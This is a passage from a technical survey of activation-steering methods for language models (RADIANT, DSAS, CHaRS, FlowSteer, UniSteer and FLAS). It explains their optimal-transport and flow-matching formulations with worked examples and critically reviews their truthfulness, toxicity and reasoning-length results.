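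The new distribution also has to satisfy a condition, which is that the probe labels at least a share $1-\gamma$ of it desirable. If $a$ is Gaussian, the probe's score is Gaussian too, with mean $\vartheta+\theta^\top\mu$ and variance $\theta^\top\Sigma\theta$. The condition then says that the mean score must lie far enough below zero:

$$\vartheta+\theta^\top\mu+\Phi^{-1}(1-\gamma)\sqrt{\theta^\top\Sigma\,\theta}\;\le\;0 .$$

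Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the quantile function of the standard Gaussian. For $\gamma=0.05$ its value is 1.645, so the mean score must be at least 1.645 standard deviations below the boundary.

This problem is not convex in $\Sigma$, so an ordinary solver might stop at a solution that isn't the best one. Writing it in terms of $S=\Sigma^{1/2}$ removes the difficulty. The square root in the condition becomes the length of the vector $S\theta$, which is a convex function of $S$, and the cost becomes a sum of squares. With an extra variable $t$ for that length, the problem is

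$$\begin{aligned}\min_{\mu,\,S,\,t}\quad &\lVert\mu-\hat\mu\rVert^2+\lVert S-\hat\Sigma^{1/2}\rVert_F^2\\ \text{subject to}\quad &\vartheta+\theta^\top\mu+\Phi^{-1}(1-\gamma)\,t\le 0,\\ &\lVert S\theta\rVert\le t,\qquad S\succeq 0 .\end{aligned}$$

The last condition requires $S$ to be positive semidefinite, meaning that $v^\top S v \ge 0$ for every vector $v$. Convex problems with this kind of condition are called semidefinite programs, and standard software finds their global optimum.

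RADIANT then maps the flagged activations to a distribution with the program's mean $\mu$ and covariance $S^2$, using the same affine formula as Singh and colleagues' covariance map. A head of Llama-7B has 128 coordinates, so its matrices are far smaller than those for a whole layer.

### One dimension shows why the spread needs a floor

Suppose a head has only one coordinate, with the probe's boundary at 0 and the undesirable side positive. The flagged activations have mean 2 and standard deviation 1, and $\gamma=0.05$. The program then has to choose a new mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$:

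$$\min\;(\mu-2)^2+(s-1)^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mu+1.645\,s\le 0,\quad s\ge 0 .$$

Narrowing the distribution makes the condition easier to meet, because a narrow distribution can sit closer to the boundary. Here the optimal standard deviation would be about −0.62 if negative values were allowed. The best allowed solution is $s=0$ and $\mu=0$, which sends every flagged activation to the same point. The probe counts a score of exactly 0 as undesirable, so the edited activations still fail its test.

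Nguyen and colleagues noticed that the distribution could collapse and found that a lower bound on the covariance improved their results. They require $S\succeq\hat\Sigma_0^{1/2}$, where $\hat\Sigma_0$ is the covariance of the desirable activations. If the desirable activations in the example have a standard deviation of 1, this constraint becomes $s\ge1$. The optimum is then $s=1$ and $\mu=-1.645$, which shifts every flagged activation by −3.645.

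| Flagged activation | Edited, without a floor | Edited, with a floor of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −2.645 |
| 2 | 0 | −1.645 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.645 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.355 |

The activations now keep their differences, but the cost rises from 5 to 13.3. The last activation stays on the undesirable side, within the 5% that the condition allows.

In one dimension, the collapse happens whenever the flagged mean lies more than $1/1.645\approx0.61$ standard deviations past the boundary. With 128 coordinates, a collapse flattens the cloud of activations along the probe's direction and does not change its spread in the other directions.

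With the floor, the map in the example is a constant shift along the probe's direction, as in ITI. Unlike ITI, RADIANT calculates the shift's length from $\gamma$ and applies the shift only to flagged activations. In more dimensions, the map can also stretch or squeeze the cloud of activations.

### TruthfulQA results

Nguyen and colleagues compared RADIANT with ITI and several newer methods. NL-ITI replaces ITI's linear probes with nonlinear ones, FLORAIN trains a low-rank edit without any probes, and LITO generates answers at increasing strengths and selects one. Few-shot prompting puts 50 worked examples in the prompt. These are the results for Llama-7B:

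| Method | True\*Info | True | MC1 | MC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 21.2% | 22.2% | 25.6% | 40.5% |
| ITI | 26.5% | 28.0% | 27.8% | 43.6% |
| NL-ITI | 29.1% | 38.0% | 33.0% | 45.7% |
| FLORAIN | 31.5% | 34.7% | 31.8% | 47.4% |
| Few-shot prompting | 36.1% | 39.8% | 34.0% | 50.3% |
| LITO | 39.1% | 41.2% | 29.2% | 47.6% |
| RADIANT | 40.4% | 44.5% | 30.9% | 46.1% |

RADIANT produced the most truthful answers, but few-shot prompting and FLORAIN beat it on both multiple-choice scores, MC1 and MC2, while NL-ITI beat it on MC1 and LITO on MC2. Its lead over LITO in True\*Info was 1.3 points here and only 0.3 on Llama3-8B. Compared with no editing, RADIANT raised True\*Info from 32.9% to 37.8% on Llama3-8B and from 51.9% to 63.7% on Llama2-chat-13B. Combining RADIANT with few-shot prompting worked better than either alone on all three models, and reached 49.3% on Llama-7B.

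RADIANT's large lead over ITI calls for some caution. Li and colleagues reported that ITI raised the truthfulness of Alpaca, a fine-tuned version of LLaMA, from 32.5% to 65.1%. When Nguyen and colleagues reproduced the experiment, ITI raised it from 30.9% to only 38.2%, while RADIANT reached 45.9%. Nguyen and colleagues attribute differences from the original results to the judges, since the GPT-3 models that Li and colleagues used were no longer available. But the two papers' scores for the unedited model nearly agree, so the change of judges doesn't obviously explain why ITI gained 7 points instead of 33.

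RADIANT helped newer models less. True\*Info rose by 1.0 point for Mistral-7B-Instruct and 2.5 points for Qwen2-7B-Instruct, if the True and True\*Info columns in the results are swapped. They probably are, because the listed True\*Info scores are higher than the True scores, which is impossible for a product of two shares.

On GPT-2 large, full fine-tuning beat RADIANT, 35.2% to 30.2%. A toxicity test used the same model and the set-up of Singh and colleagues. RADIANT and their covariance map both left 9% of continuations toxic, but RADIANT had a lower perplexity (27.1, compared with 30.7 for the map).

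### Which part of RADIANT helps

Swapping parts between RADIANT and ITI on Llama-7B suggests that the map matters more than the choice of heads. ITI's shift on RADIANT's heads scored 26.9% on True\*Info, hardly better than ITI itself, while RADIANT's map on ITI's heads scored 36.7%. But the experiment didn't match the sizes of the edits, so RADIANT's map may have done better only because it moved the activations farther.

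The True\*Info score also depended on the probes' training loss. It was 30.4% with ordinary cross-entropy, 37.6% with cross-entropy weighted to penalize missed texts more, and 40.4% with the smoothed error rates. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from the weighting, which makes the probes flag more texts. On Llama3-8B, weighted cross-entropy had a slightly higher True\*Info score than the smoothed rates (38.4% against 37.8%) but a lower share of true answers.

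The sweep over the weight $w$ supports the same conclusion. Scores rose as the probes flagged more truthful answers, up to 78% of them, and fell only when the probes flagged nearly everything. Some selectivity may therefore help, but the best setting is closer to editing everything than to editing only false answers. It is also unclear how independent these settings are of the final test, because Nguyen and colleagues describe the sweep as a validation result, yet its best score, 40.36%, is identical to their main test result.

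The maps carried over to other question sets to some extent. Nguyen and colleagues fitted them on TruthfulQA and applied them to the general questions of NQOpen, where True\*Info rose from 17.2% to 20.7%, compared with 17.0% with ITI. On the trivia questions of TriviaQA, it rose from 87.8% to 92.4%, compared with 91.1% with ITI. In long factual descriptions, the share of correct facts rose by only about one percentage point on Qwen2 and Mistral in a 120-sample test. Creative writing got slightly worse. Qwen2's rating fell from 593 to 579, compared with 555 with ITI.

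Solving the semidefinite program took about 52 seconds per head on Llama-7B, or nearly half an hour for all 32 heads in a layer. Generating an answer took 3.1% longer with RADIANT and 2.5% longer with ITI. Because all of RADIANT's edits are in one layer, they can run in parallel, which reduced the added time to about 1.5%.

### What the guarantee covers

Nguyen and colleagues describe their edit as having a probabilistic guarantee that, afterward, the probe will label at least a share $1-\gamma$ of the activations desirable. This follows from the program if the flagged activations are Gaussian, but they can't be exactly Gaussian, since by definition they all lie on one side of the probe's boundary.

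In practice, Nguyen and colleagues replace $\Phi^{-1}(1-\gamma)$ with a number $\Gamma$ that they set directly, instead of choosing $\gamma$. They try several values and settle on 15, which would correspond to a $\gamma$ of about $4\times10^{-51}$. In the one-dimensional example, $\Gamma=15$ would move the flagged mean from 2 to −15, 15 standard deviations past the boundary.

Even without the Gaussian assumption, such a large $\Gamma$ keeps the share of flagged activations small. For any distribution, at most a fraction $1/(1+k^2)$ of draws lies $k$ or more standard deviations above the mean. The probe would therefore flag at most 0.44% of the activations used for fitting with $\Gamma=15$, compared with at most 27% with $\Gamma=1.645$.

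The guarantee covers only how one head's probe labels an activation, so the text can still be false. The most accurate probe that Li and colleagues found in LLaMA-7B misclassified about one answer in six. Moving an activation across the probe's boundary also doesn't give the model a fact it lacks.

| $\Gamma$ | True\*Info | Informative answers |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 21.2% | 95.5% |
| 5 | 26.1% | 92.0% |
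| 10 | 33.0% | 91.5% |
| 15 | 40.4% | 90.8% |
| 20 | 36.6% | 84.2% |

Under the Gaussian model, all but about 3 in 10 million edited activations already fall on the desirable side at $\Gamma=5$, but True\*Info rises by only five points. Increasing $\Gamma$ to 15 barely changes the probe's labels but adds another 14 points. Above 15, the text becomes less natural and informativeness falls. So $\Gamma$ behaves like the strength of a steering vector, and the researcher still has to find a good value by testing.

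### A strength for every token

*Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (DSAS), first posted in December 2025, uses the probe's probability as a continuous strength. Unlike RADIANT, which has its own map, DSAS works with any steering map, such as CAA, ITI or LinEAS. The researcher fits the map first, and DSAS then sets how much of it to apply to each token at each layer.

DSAS needs a third set of texts, the control set, which the edit should leave alone. For toxicity, the control texts can be more harmless text. In the banana experiment, the target texts are all refusals, so a probe trained on only the source and target texts might learn just to recognise refusals and flag ordinary stories for editing. The control texts for this experiment were sentences with the same structure as the banana sentences but about other things, such as the scientific name of the domestic cat.

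At each layer, DSAS averages the activations over the tokens of each source and control text. It reduces these averages to five dimensions with principal component analysis and trains a logistic regression to separate the two sets. During generation, it applies the regression to each token, and the resulting probability $g(h)$ is the strength in the formula above. DSAS trains on averages because nobody has labelled the individual tokens, and a toxic sentence can begin with harmless words.

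Trained on 32 toxic and 32 harmless sentences, the regressions correctly classified between 76% and 80% of 600 new comments. Their probabilities were also close to the observed frequencies, differing by 2.5 to 4.9 percentage points on average. The researchers then tested individual tokens in posts where people had marked the toxic words. Within a toxic post, a marked token received a higher strength than an unmarked one 70% to 76% of the time. This is well above the 50% expected by chance, but it means DSAS often steers the wrong words.

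DSAS usually works best with a global strength $\lambda$ above 1, although in transport theory a strength of 1 already matches the source to the target. The maps come from averages over tokens, which lie closer together than the tokens themselves. In Gemma2-2B, the means of toxic and harmless tokens were 2.84 times as far apart as the means of the averaged texts. The true ratio may be smaller, because the researchers used the regression to select clearly toxic and clearly harmless tokens, which pulls the two groups apart.

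If a regression learns nothing useful, its probabilities stay near one half, so DSAS steers everything at about half strength. For layers with poor cross-validation accuracy $A$, the researchers also tried switching DSAS off or multiplying the strength by $2A-1$, which is zero when the regression does no better than chance.

### Training the strength and the map together

DSAS can also learn its strength at the same time as the slopes and intercepts of LinEAS. Since the LinEAS loss $\mathcal C$ alone pushes the strength close to 1 everywhere, the joint version adds a penalty for changing control texts:

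$$\mathcal C+\kappa\sum_\ell\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big\lVert \hat c^{(i)}_\ell-c^{(i)}_\ell\big\rVert^2 .$$

Here $c^{(i)}_\ell$ is the average activation of control text $i$ at layer $\ell$ in the unedited model, and $\hat c^{(i)}_\ell$ is the same average in the edited model. Sorting is unnecessary because each control text is paired with itself before the edit. During training, the source term pushes the strength up for toxic text and the control term pushes it down for harmless text, so no separate classifier is needed to tell them apart.

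The weight $\kappa$ matters little over a wide range. In one set of tests on Qwen-1.5B, toxicity stayed between 12% and 13% for $\kappa$ from 0.02 to 5. At $\kappa = 50$, the penalty suppressed most of the steering and toxicity rose to 23%, close to the unedited model's 25.5%.

Joint training is also relevant to Nguyen and colleagues' objection to editing several layers. Ordinary DSAS trains its regressions on unedited activations, but during generation they receive activations that earlier layers have edited. The joint version trains them on edited activations, but it was not consistently better. The mismatch may therefore matter less than Nguyen and colleagues feared, at least when the editing strength falls as earlier edits take effect.

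### How much DSAS gains

The main test used TET, the set of prompts designed to elicit toxic answers. For each method, the researchers report the lowest toxicity it reached while, relative to the unedited model, perplexity on Wikipedia rose by at most 5% and MMLU accuracy fell by at most 3%. The unedited models' toxicity rates differ from those in the earlier LinEAS tests, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable.

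| Method | Qwen-1.5B | Gemma2-2B | Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 25.5% | 18.5% | 29.4% |
| CAA | 13.7% | 4.5% | 14.2% |
| CAA with DSAS | 8.6% | 3.5% | 9.8% |
| ITI | 16.5% | 7.0% | 18.8% |
| ITI with DSAS | 11.8% | 3.2% | 13.8% |
| LinEAS | 9.8% | 6.5% | 15.6% |
| LinEAS with DSAS | 4.0% | 2.3% | 12.8% |
| LinEAS with DSAS, trained together | 5.2% | 1.6% | 12.9% |
| CAST | 11.5% | 14.1% | 11.1% |
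| MERA | 13.2% | 4.6% | 15.3% |
| AlphaSteer | 11.4% | 6.9% | 16.3% |

DSAS lowered toxicity for all three steering methods on all three models, in some cases by more than half. The gain comes from stronger steering, which would spoil ordinary text if DSAS didn't mostly leave that text unedited. The results were less clear when the strength was fixed at 2 with DSAS and 1 without it. For LinEAS on Gemma2-2B's attention outputs, DSAS gave higher toxicity (7.8% against 6.5%) but slightly better perplexity and MMLU accuracy.

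The last three methods in the table are also conditional. CAST, by Bruce Lee and colleagues, decides once per generation whether to edit activations. It rarely switched on for Gemma2-2B, so it preserved the model's abilities but left most of the toxicity in place. On Qwen-7B, it did better than every method except CAA with DSAS. AlphaSteer, by Leheng Sheng and colleagues, learns a full matrix that leaves harmless activations nearly unchanged. The DSAS researchers suspect that 32 texts are too few to learn so many parameters.

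MERA, by Anna Hedström and colleagues, resembles RADIANT without the floor on spread. It moves each flagged activation by the shortest vector that brings the probe's probability down to a chosen level, so all of them end up on the same flat surface, with no spread along the probe's direction. It still reduced toxicity more than plain ITI on all three models. The floor may therefore matter less for toxicity than it did for RADIANT's truthfulness scores.

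DSAS adds little computation. Models generated text between 2% and 6% more slowly than with CAA alone.

DSAS also doesn't improve the quality of an edit once the edit is on. In the banana experiment, "Once upon a time" again led to a story about an old man, this time with many children. For the monkey, ITI with DSAS replaced the bananas with cheese, but CAA with DSAS produced a monkey that "lives in the file 1.txt".

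The damage tests may also make DSAS look less damaging than it is. Wikipedia sentences and exam questions look very different from toxic comments, so a probe can easily avoid flagging them. A news report that quotes an insult, or a question about the history of a slur, would be harder to tell from toxic text, and the toxicity experiments don't measure how steering affects such cases.

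## Clusters, flows and random edits

DSAS varies how far each activation moves, but one affine map still sets the target for every activation. A single map may not suit a source made up of several kinds of text. For example, toxic comments include insults and threats, and the harmless counterpart of a threat may lie in a different direction from that of an insult.

### When one affine map does nothing

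Suppose the source has two equally large clusters, centred at $(4,1)$ and $(-4,-1)$. Both are tall and narrow, with a standard deviation of 1 horizontally and 4 vertically. The target also has two equally large clusters, centred at $(1,4)$ and $(-1,-4)$, but these are wide and flat, with a standard deviation of 4 horizontally and 1 vertically. Pairing each source cluster with the nearer target cluster moves the right-hand source cluster by $(-3,3)$ and the left-hand one by $(3,-3)$, in opposite directions.

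Source and target have the same overall mean, $(0,0)$, and the same overall covariance:

$$\begin{pmatrix}17&4\\4&17\end{pmatrix}.$$

The difference-of-means vector is therefore zero and the map that matches mean and covariance is the identity, so neither moves any points. Yet the centre of the right-hand source cluster lies in the gap between the two target clusters, three standard deviations below the nearer one.

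| Source activation | One map for mean and covariance | A shift for each cluster | A shift and reshaping for each cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 1) | (4, 1) | (1, 4) | (1, 4) |
| (4, 5) | (4, 5) | (1, 8) | (1, 5) |
| (−4, −1) | (−4, −1) | (−1, −4) | (−1, −4) |

Shifting each cluster separately puts the centres in the right place but leaves the clusters tall and narrow, so the second activation ends up four standard deviations above its target centre. The last column shows the result of applying the Gaussian map from the earlier section to each pair of clusters. The squared Wasserstein distance between paired clusters is 36 at the start, 18 after the shifts and zero after the Gaussian map.

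### Matching clusters to clusters

*Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (CHaRS) uses the third column's approach. It models the source and target as mixtures of Gaussian clusters and fits the edit in three steps.

1. It divides the source activations into $K$ clusters with k-means, an algorithm that assigns each point to the nearest of $K$ centres, and does the same for the target. This gives source centres $a_i$ and target centres $b_j$, and the share of activations in each cluster.
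2. It decides how much of each source cluster should go to each target cluster. The amounts $P_{ij}$ have to add up to the cluster sizes on both sides, and they minimise $\sum_{ij}P_{ij}\lVert a_i-b_j\rVert^2$ plus a small term that favours spreading each cluster over several targets. That term makes the problem fast to solve and keeps the calculation numerically stable.
3. It edits an activation $h$ by adding a weighted average of the shifts between clusters:

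$$h\;\mapsto\;h+\alpha\sum_{i,j}w_{ij}(h)\,(b_j-a_i),\qquad w_{ij}(h)\propto P_{ij}\,\exp\!\Big(\!-\frac{\lVert h-a_i\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big).$$

The weights sum to one and are larger for clusters whose centres are closer to $h$. The edit therefore changes gradually as $h$ moves between clusters, whereas a hard assignment would make it jump. With $K=1$, the formula reduces to the ordinary difference of means.

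The width $\sigma$ determines how much the edit depends on the cluster. A common rule sets $\sigma^2$ to the median squared distance from $h$ to the centres. In the example, the activation $(4,1)$ sits exactly on a source centre, but under this rule the other cluster still gets 27% of the weight. Since the two shifts point in opposite directions, they partly cancel, and the activation moves to about $(2.6,2.4)$ instead of $(1,4)$. Taken literally, the paper sets $\sigma$ itself to the median squared distance, which would make the weights almost equal and move the activation by less than 0.1.

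Adding more clusters doesn't solve the problem. A centre whose squared distance is 20% below the median gets only 11% more weight than one at the median. Differences this small are likely in a space with thousands of dimensions, because most of an activation's distance to any centre comes from variation unrelated to the clusters. CHaRS may therefore behave more like a steering vector with a modest correction than like $K$ separate edits.

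A variant, CHaRS-PCT, simplifies the correction further by keeping only the directions in which the shifts $b_j-a_i$ vary most. The shifts vary around their average in at most $2K-2$ directions, because each set of $K$ centres varies around its mean in at most $K-1$.

### What clustering gains

The CHaRS researchers repeated Rodríguez and colleagues' toxicity test, fitting one layer after another as AcT does.

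| Model and method | Toxic (classifier) | Toxic (chat model) | Perplexity on Wikipedia | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B, no edit | 2.9% | 10.8% | 14.40 | 53.0% |
| Linear-AcT | 0.7% | 4.6% | 14.62 | 51.8% |
| CHaRS | 0.5% | 3.6% | 15.06 | 50.7% |
| Llama3-8B, no edit | 4.8% | 14.6% | 9.17 | 65.5% |
| Linear-AcT | 1.9% | 7.7% | 9.32 | 64.6% |
| CHaRS | 1.2% | 4.8% | 9.85 | 64.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, no edit | 3.4% | 10.3% | 10.13 | 74.3% |
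| Linear-AcT | 1.8% | 6.1% | 10.36 | 73.7% |
| CHaRS | 1.0% | 5.0% | 10.61 | 73.4% |

CHaRS left less toxicity in the output of all three models. The researchers write that it doesn't reduce general language ability, but it raised perplexity on Wikipedia two to five times as much as Linear-AcT did and lowered MMLU accuracy slightly more on each model. It may have removed more toxicity partly because it edits the activations more strongly.

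Linear-AcT also did worse here than in the original tests, where Rodríguez and colleagues used it to cut Llama3-8B's toxic share by 77%. In this table, it cut the share by 60%, and CHaRS cut it by 74%. CHaRS with $K=1$ would have been a more informative baseline because it would isolate the effect of the clusters, but the toxicity results don't include it.

The evidence from images is somewhat stronger. Forty-four people compared pairs of images from FLUX.1, an image generator steered towards a "cyberpunk" or a "sketch" style with either CHaRS or Linear-AcT. For the sketch style, CHaRS won 79% of the comparisons on style and 63% on matching the caption. For cyberpunk, the figures were 54% and 60%.

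CHaRS adds almost nothing to the running time. In one test on Qwen2.5-7B, the model produced 4,725 tokens a second with CHaRS and 4,727 with a plain steering vector. But the user has to choose $K$, and in the researchers' experiments on refusal, values from 1 to 15 showed no clear trend. Giving every cluster its own variances made the results worse, although the two-cluster example seems to call for it. The researchers suspect that each cluster had too few activations to estimate its variances reliably.

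### Flow matching step by step

Clusters are one way to let the direction of an edit depend on the activation. Another is flow matching, a technique from image generation in which a neural network learns the directions. The network predicts a velocity for every position in activation space and every time $t$ between 0 and 1, and an activation follows these velocities from the source to the target.

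Training repeats four steps:

1. Draw a source activation $x_0$ and a target activation $x_1$.
2. Draw a random time $t$ and compute the point $x_t=(1-t)\,x_0+t\,x_1$ on the straight line between them.
3. Ask the network for the velocity $v(x_t,t)$ at that point.
4. Adjust the network to reduce $\lVert v(x_t,t)-(x_1-x_0)\rVert^2$, the squared difference from the velocity that would lead straight from $x_0$ to $x_1$.

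Many of these lines can pass through the same point at the same time, and the network's input doesn't identify which one it is on. The prediction with the smallest squared error is therefore the average of their velocities. This average is enough to reproduce the target distribution. If particles moving along separate lines each switch to the average velocity of the particles around them, their individual paths change, but just as many particles cross any boundary at any moment. The density therefore changes over time as before and reaches the target. The new paths usually curve because the average velocity changes along the way.

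To edit an activation, the program starts at $x=h$ and moves in small steps. With $N$ steps of equal length, the simplest scheme, Euler's method, repeats

$$x\;\leftarrow\;x+\frac1N\,v(x,t),\qquad t\leftarrow t+\frac1N .$$

The guarantee holds for a perfect network and infinitely many steps. With few steps, the result can be far from the target distribution. Suppose the source and target are both Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 in some coordinate, and training pairs the activations at random. At $t=0$, $x_0$ contains no information about its partner, so the best prediction is the velocity that leads to the target mean. A single step therefore moves every activation to that mean in that coordinate.

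| Euler steps | Standard deviation after the edit (target: 1) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 0.88 |
| Infinitely many | 1 |

Better pairing reduces this error. If each $x_0$ were paired with its optimal transport partner, the lines would not cross and one step would be exact. In practice, a program can only pair activations within a small batch, so an activation gets a different partner each time it is drawn.

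Finite data are a separate problem, because the velocity field that fits a sample perfectly leads only to the target activations in that sample. A network of limited size smooths the field, which is desirable, but how it does so depends on the network and not on the theory.

### From verbose to concise reasoning

TruthFlow, by Hanyu Wang and colleagues (2025), uses flow matching to make a model's output more truthful. *Steering Large Reasoning Models towards Concise Reasoning via Flow Matching* presents FlowSteer, which uses flow matching to cut long stretches of doubt and rechecking from a model's reasoning.

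FlowSteer takes its data from the models' own solutions to problems in the MATH training set. Keywords such as "Wait" and "Alternatively" mark a step as reflection or a change of approach. The activations at the end of these steps form the source, and those from steps that continue the calculation form the target. The models are two distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and QwQ-32B. For each model, the researchers collected between 55,000 and 79,000 pairs of activations from one layer. During generation, FlowSteer edits the activation at every blank line between steps.

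Its main baseline, SEAL, adds a difference-of-means vector, computed from the same data, at the same layer and tokens. The comparison therefore isolates the effect of the edit's form better than most in this field.

With plain flow matching, the steered 1.5B model solved only 0.4% of the problems in the MATH500 test. A few coordinates of a language model's activations have values far larger than the rest, and these dominated the squared error. To fix this, the researchers rescaled each coordinate by its median and interquartile range, which outliers hardly affect, and replaced the squared error with the Huber loss, which grows only linearly for errors above 1. The model solved 78.6% of the problems with both changes, but less than 2% with either one alone.

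The Huber loss weakens the theory, since the average velocity is the best prediction only under squared error. The researchers argue that the two losses coincide once training has brought the errors below 1. That can't be true of every pair, because lines that cross have different velocities and the network can predict only one velocity at the crossing point.

Some activations then hardly moved, because the source and target lie close together and pairing neighbours makes the target velocities even smaller. Rescaling the source and target separately probably adds to this, because it gives both the same median and spread in every coordinate before the flow begins.

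To push these activations along, FlowSteer approximates each distribution by a Gaussian with no correlations and computes the direction in which an activation becomes more typical of the target and less typical of the source:

$$g=\Sigma_Q^{-1}(\mu_Q-x)-\Sigma_P^{-1}(\mu_P-x).$$

It then follows $v+\eta g-(v^\top\bar g)\,\bar g$ instead of $v$, where $\bar g$ is $g$ scaled to length 1 and $\eta$ is usually close to 1. The last term removes all of the learned movement along $g$, so the activation moves in that direction at speed $\eta\lVert g\rVert$ whatever the network predicts, although the researchers describe the change as a correction that fades when the learned velocity is large. With the last term, the flow no longer carries the source to the target, even in theory. If the two covariances were equal, $g$ would be the same for every activation, and the movement along $g$ would be an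 ordinary steering vector.

### How close FlowSteer gets

The researchers measured the distance between steered and target activations in several ways, including the Fréchet distance. This is the squared Wasserstein distance between two Gaussians with the same means and covariances as the two sets of activations.

| Fréchet distance to the target | 1.5B | 7B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 8,227 | 22,785 | 67,647 |
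| SEAL | 4,640 | 17,158 | 44,988 |
| FlowSteer | 690 | 4,701 | 5,658 |

FlowSteer removes between 79% and 92% of the distance, so the transport isn't exact, even under conditions that should favor it. The researchers measured this on activations from the MATH training set, which also supplied the fitting data, and they don't mention a separate set of activations for the test. The network had also gone through its fitting sample at least 1,000 times.

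The SEAL row shows that less than half of the distance comes from the difference between the means. The rest comes from the covariances, which a shift can't change. But an affine map that matches the mean and covariance would bring this particular distance to zero on the data used to fit it. The table therefore shows that a shift is too simple, but not that a neural network is necessary. FlowSteer didn't test an affine map.

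In the next table, accuracy is the average over four sets of mathematics problems and one set of programming problems, and the token count is the average length of an answer. The row without the Gaussian term averages the scores from the researchers' ablation. AlphaOne controls reasoning length by inserting tokens.

| | 1.5B accuracy | 1.5B tokens | 7B accuracy | 7B tokens | 32B accuracy | 32B tokens |
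|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 44.2% | 6,936 | 68.5% | 5,327 | 81.4% | 5,446 |
| AlphaOne | 52.8% | 4,329 | 71.2% | 4,523 | 80.1% | 4,079 |
| SEAL | 56.5% | 5,341 | 73.1% | 4,605 | 82.4% | 5,072 |
| FlowSteer without the Gaussian term | 52.3% | 5,615 | 71.5% | 4,444 | 83.5% | 4,927 |
| FlowSteer | 58.0% | 5,083 | 74.5% | 4,181 | 87.1% | 4,922 |

The full FlowSteer method beats SEAL on both measures for every model. Without the Gaussian term, though, its learned flow is less accurate than SEAL's single vector on the two smaller models. Much of FlowSteer's advantage therefore comes from this simple term, and a fair comparison would add the same term to SEAL.

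The largest gain, on the 32B model, also depends on few questions. About 70% of FlowSteer's lead over SEAL in the average comes from AIME24, one of the five sets, where it solved five more of the 30 problems. The researchers ran each method only once.

Training took up to 24 hours on a single GPU, whereas computing a difference of means takes seconds. The network increases the model's parameter count by 0.6% to 3.1%. It slowed the 32B model from 27.7 to 25.9 tokens a second, but the answers were shorter, so the average answer took 190 seconds, compared with 197 without steering.

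### Flows that start from noise

FlowSteer needs a new network for each pair of source and target. *UniSteer* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains one network for many purposes by giving it a description of the desired text, such as "Be concise and harmless". Its flow starts from Gaussian noise instead of source activations, and learns to turn that noise into the activations the language model has when it processes text that fits the description.

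To edit an activation, UniSteer runs the flow backwards under a description of the current text, which makes the activation more like noise, and then forwards from there under the target description. The strength $\lambda$ sets how far back the first run goes. At $\lambda=0$ the activation doesn't change. At $\lambda=1$ it goes all the way back to noise, and only the noise vector links the result to the original. If both descriptions are the same and the integration is exact, the activation returns to its original value.

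For Gaussian distributions, we can work out what a full-strength edit does. The backward flow whitens the activation and the forward flow gives it the target's mean and covariance, so the whole edit is

$$T(h)=\mu_Q+\Sigma_Q^{1/2}\,\Sigma_P^{-1/2}\,(h-\mu_P).$$

This matches the target's mean and covariance, but it isn't the optimal transport map unless the two clouds have the same axes. The difference can be small. In the earlier example with an upright and a slanted ellipse, the mean squared distance is 16.36, compared with 16 for the optimal map. So passing activations through noise doesn't necessarily scramble them, at least for simple distributions.

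Shi and colleagues trained the network on about 270,000 texts for each of three models: Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B. A separate small language model turns the description into vectors for the network. The baselines include CAA, low-rank learned edits and ODESteer. ODESteer, by Hongjue Zhao and colleagues (2026), moves activations along a differential equation built from a barrier function, an idea from control theory. Unlike UniSteer, the baselines must be fitted separately for each trait or concept.

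UniSteer scored highest on all three models in a test of personality traits such as sycophancy. The score is the average strength of the trait, counting only answers that a judge model rated above 40 for coherence, so an edit that turned many answers into nonsense could still score well. The training data came partly from the same collections as the tests of traits, concepts and multiple constraints, so good results on those tests are weak evidence of how well UniSteer handles unfamiliar kinds of descriptions.

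The same network can classify activations. Shi and colleagues run an activation partway backward through the flow and then forward again under each candidate label, such as "toxic" and "non-toxic", and choose the label that reproduces it best. Exact integration would reproduce the activation perfectly under every label, so the classifier must be using the solver's numerical errors. These are presumably smaller when the label fits and the flow near the activation is smoother.

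### Training on text instead of activations

All the flows so far aim at a set of target activations. FLAS, the method in *Beyond Steering Vector* (Jin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), has no target distribution. It also uses a network to predict velocities from the activation, the time and a description of a concept, but it trains that network on the model's output. Training moves the activations along the flow in three Euler steps, runs the rest of the model from there, and adjusts the network to make a sample answer about the concept more probable.

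Training uses the same three integration steps as generation, so the network learns velocities that work with three steps, and the coarse integration isn't an error. But FLAS doesn't guarantee where the activations end up. How long the flow runs sets the strength of the edit. Jin and colleagues draw this time at random between 0.5 and 2 during training, so that the network learns to work at different strengths. They also penalise velocities that point the same way for different concepts, because the network otherwise tends to learn one direction for all of them.

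They tested FLAS on AxBench, a benchmark in which a model must follow an instruction while including an unrelated concept in its response. A judge model gives 0 to 2 points each for the concept, the instruction and fluency. The score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is zero if any of them is zero. They trained the network on about 16,000 concepts, and the table shows results on 100 others.

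| | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.762 | 1.091 |
| HyperSteer | 0.608 | 0.934 |
| FLAS | 1.015 | 1.113 |

HyperSteer is a network that turns a concept's description into a single steering vector. Older methods can't handle unseen concepts, and they do much worse even when fitted to each concept separately. On Gemma-2-2B, a difference of means scored 0.178 and AcT scored 0.187.

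Jin and colleagues call FLAS the first learned steering method to beat prompting consistently on this benchmark. Its lead over prompting is clear on the smaller model, but on the larger one it is 0.022, less than the uncertainty they report for FLAS's score on the smaller model. AxBench's list of unseen concepts isn't public, so they drew a new one. They took most of the other methods' scores from earlier papers, so the methods in the table weren't all tested on exactly the same concepts.

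In ablations on the 2B model, FLAS scored 0.837 with one Euler step instead of three, which makes the edit a single displacement that depends on the activation and the concept. It scored 0.970 with two steps, 1.015 with three and 1.020 with ten. Extra steps help, but one step already beats prompting and HyperSteer. The amount of training data matters at least as much, since FLAS did worse than prompting when trained on 1,900 concepts or fewer.

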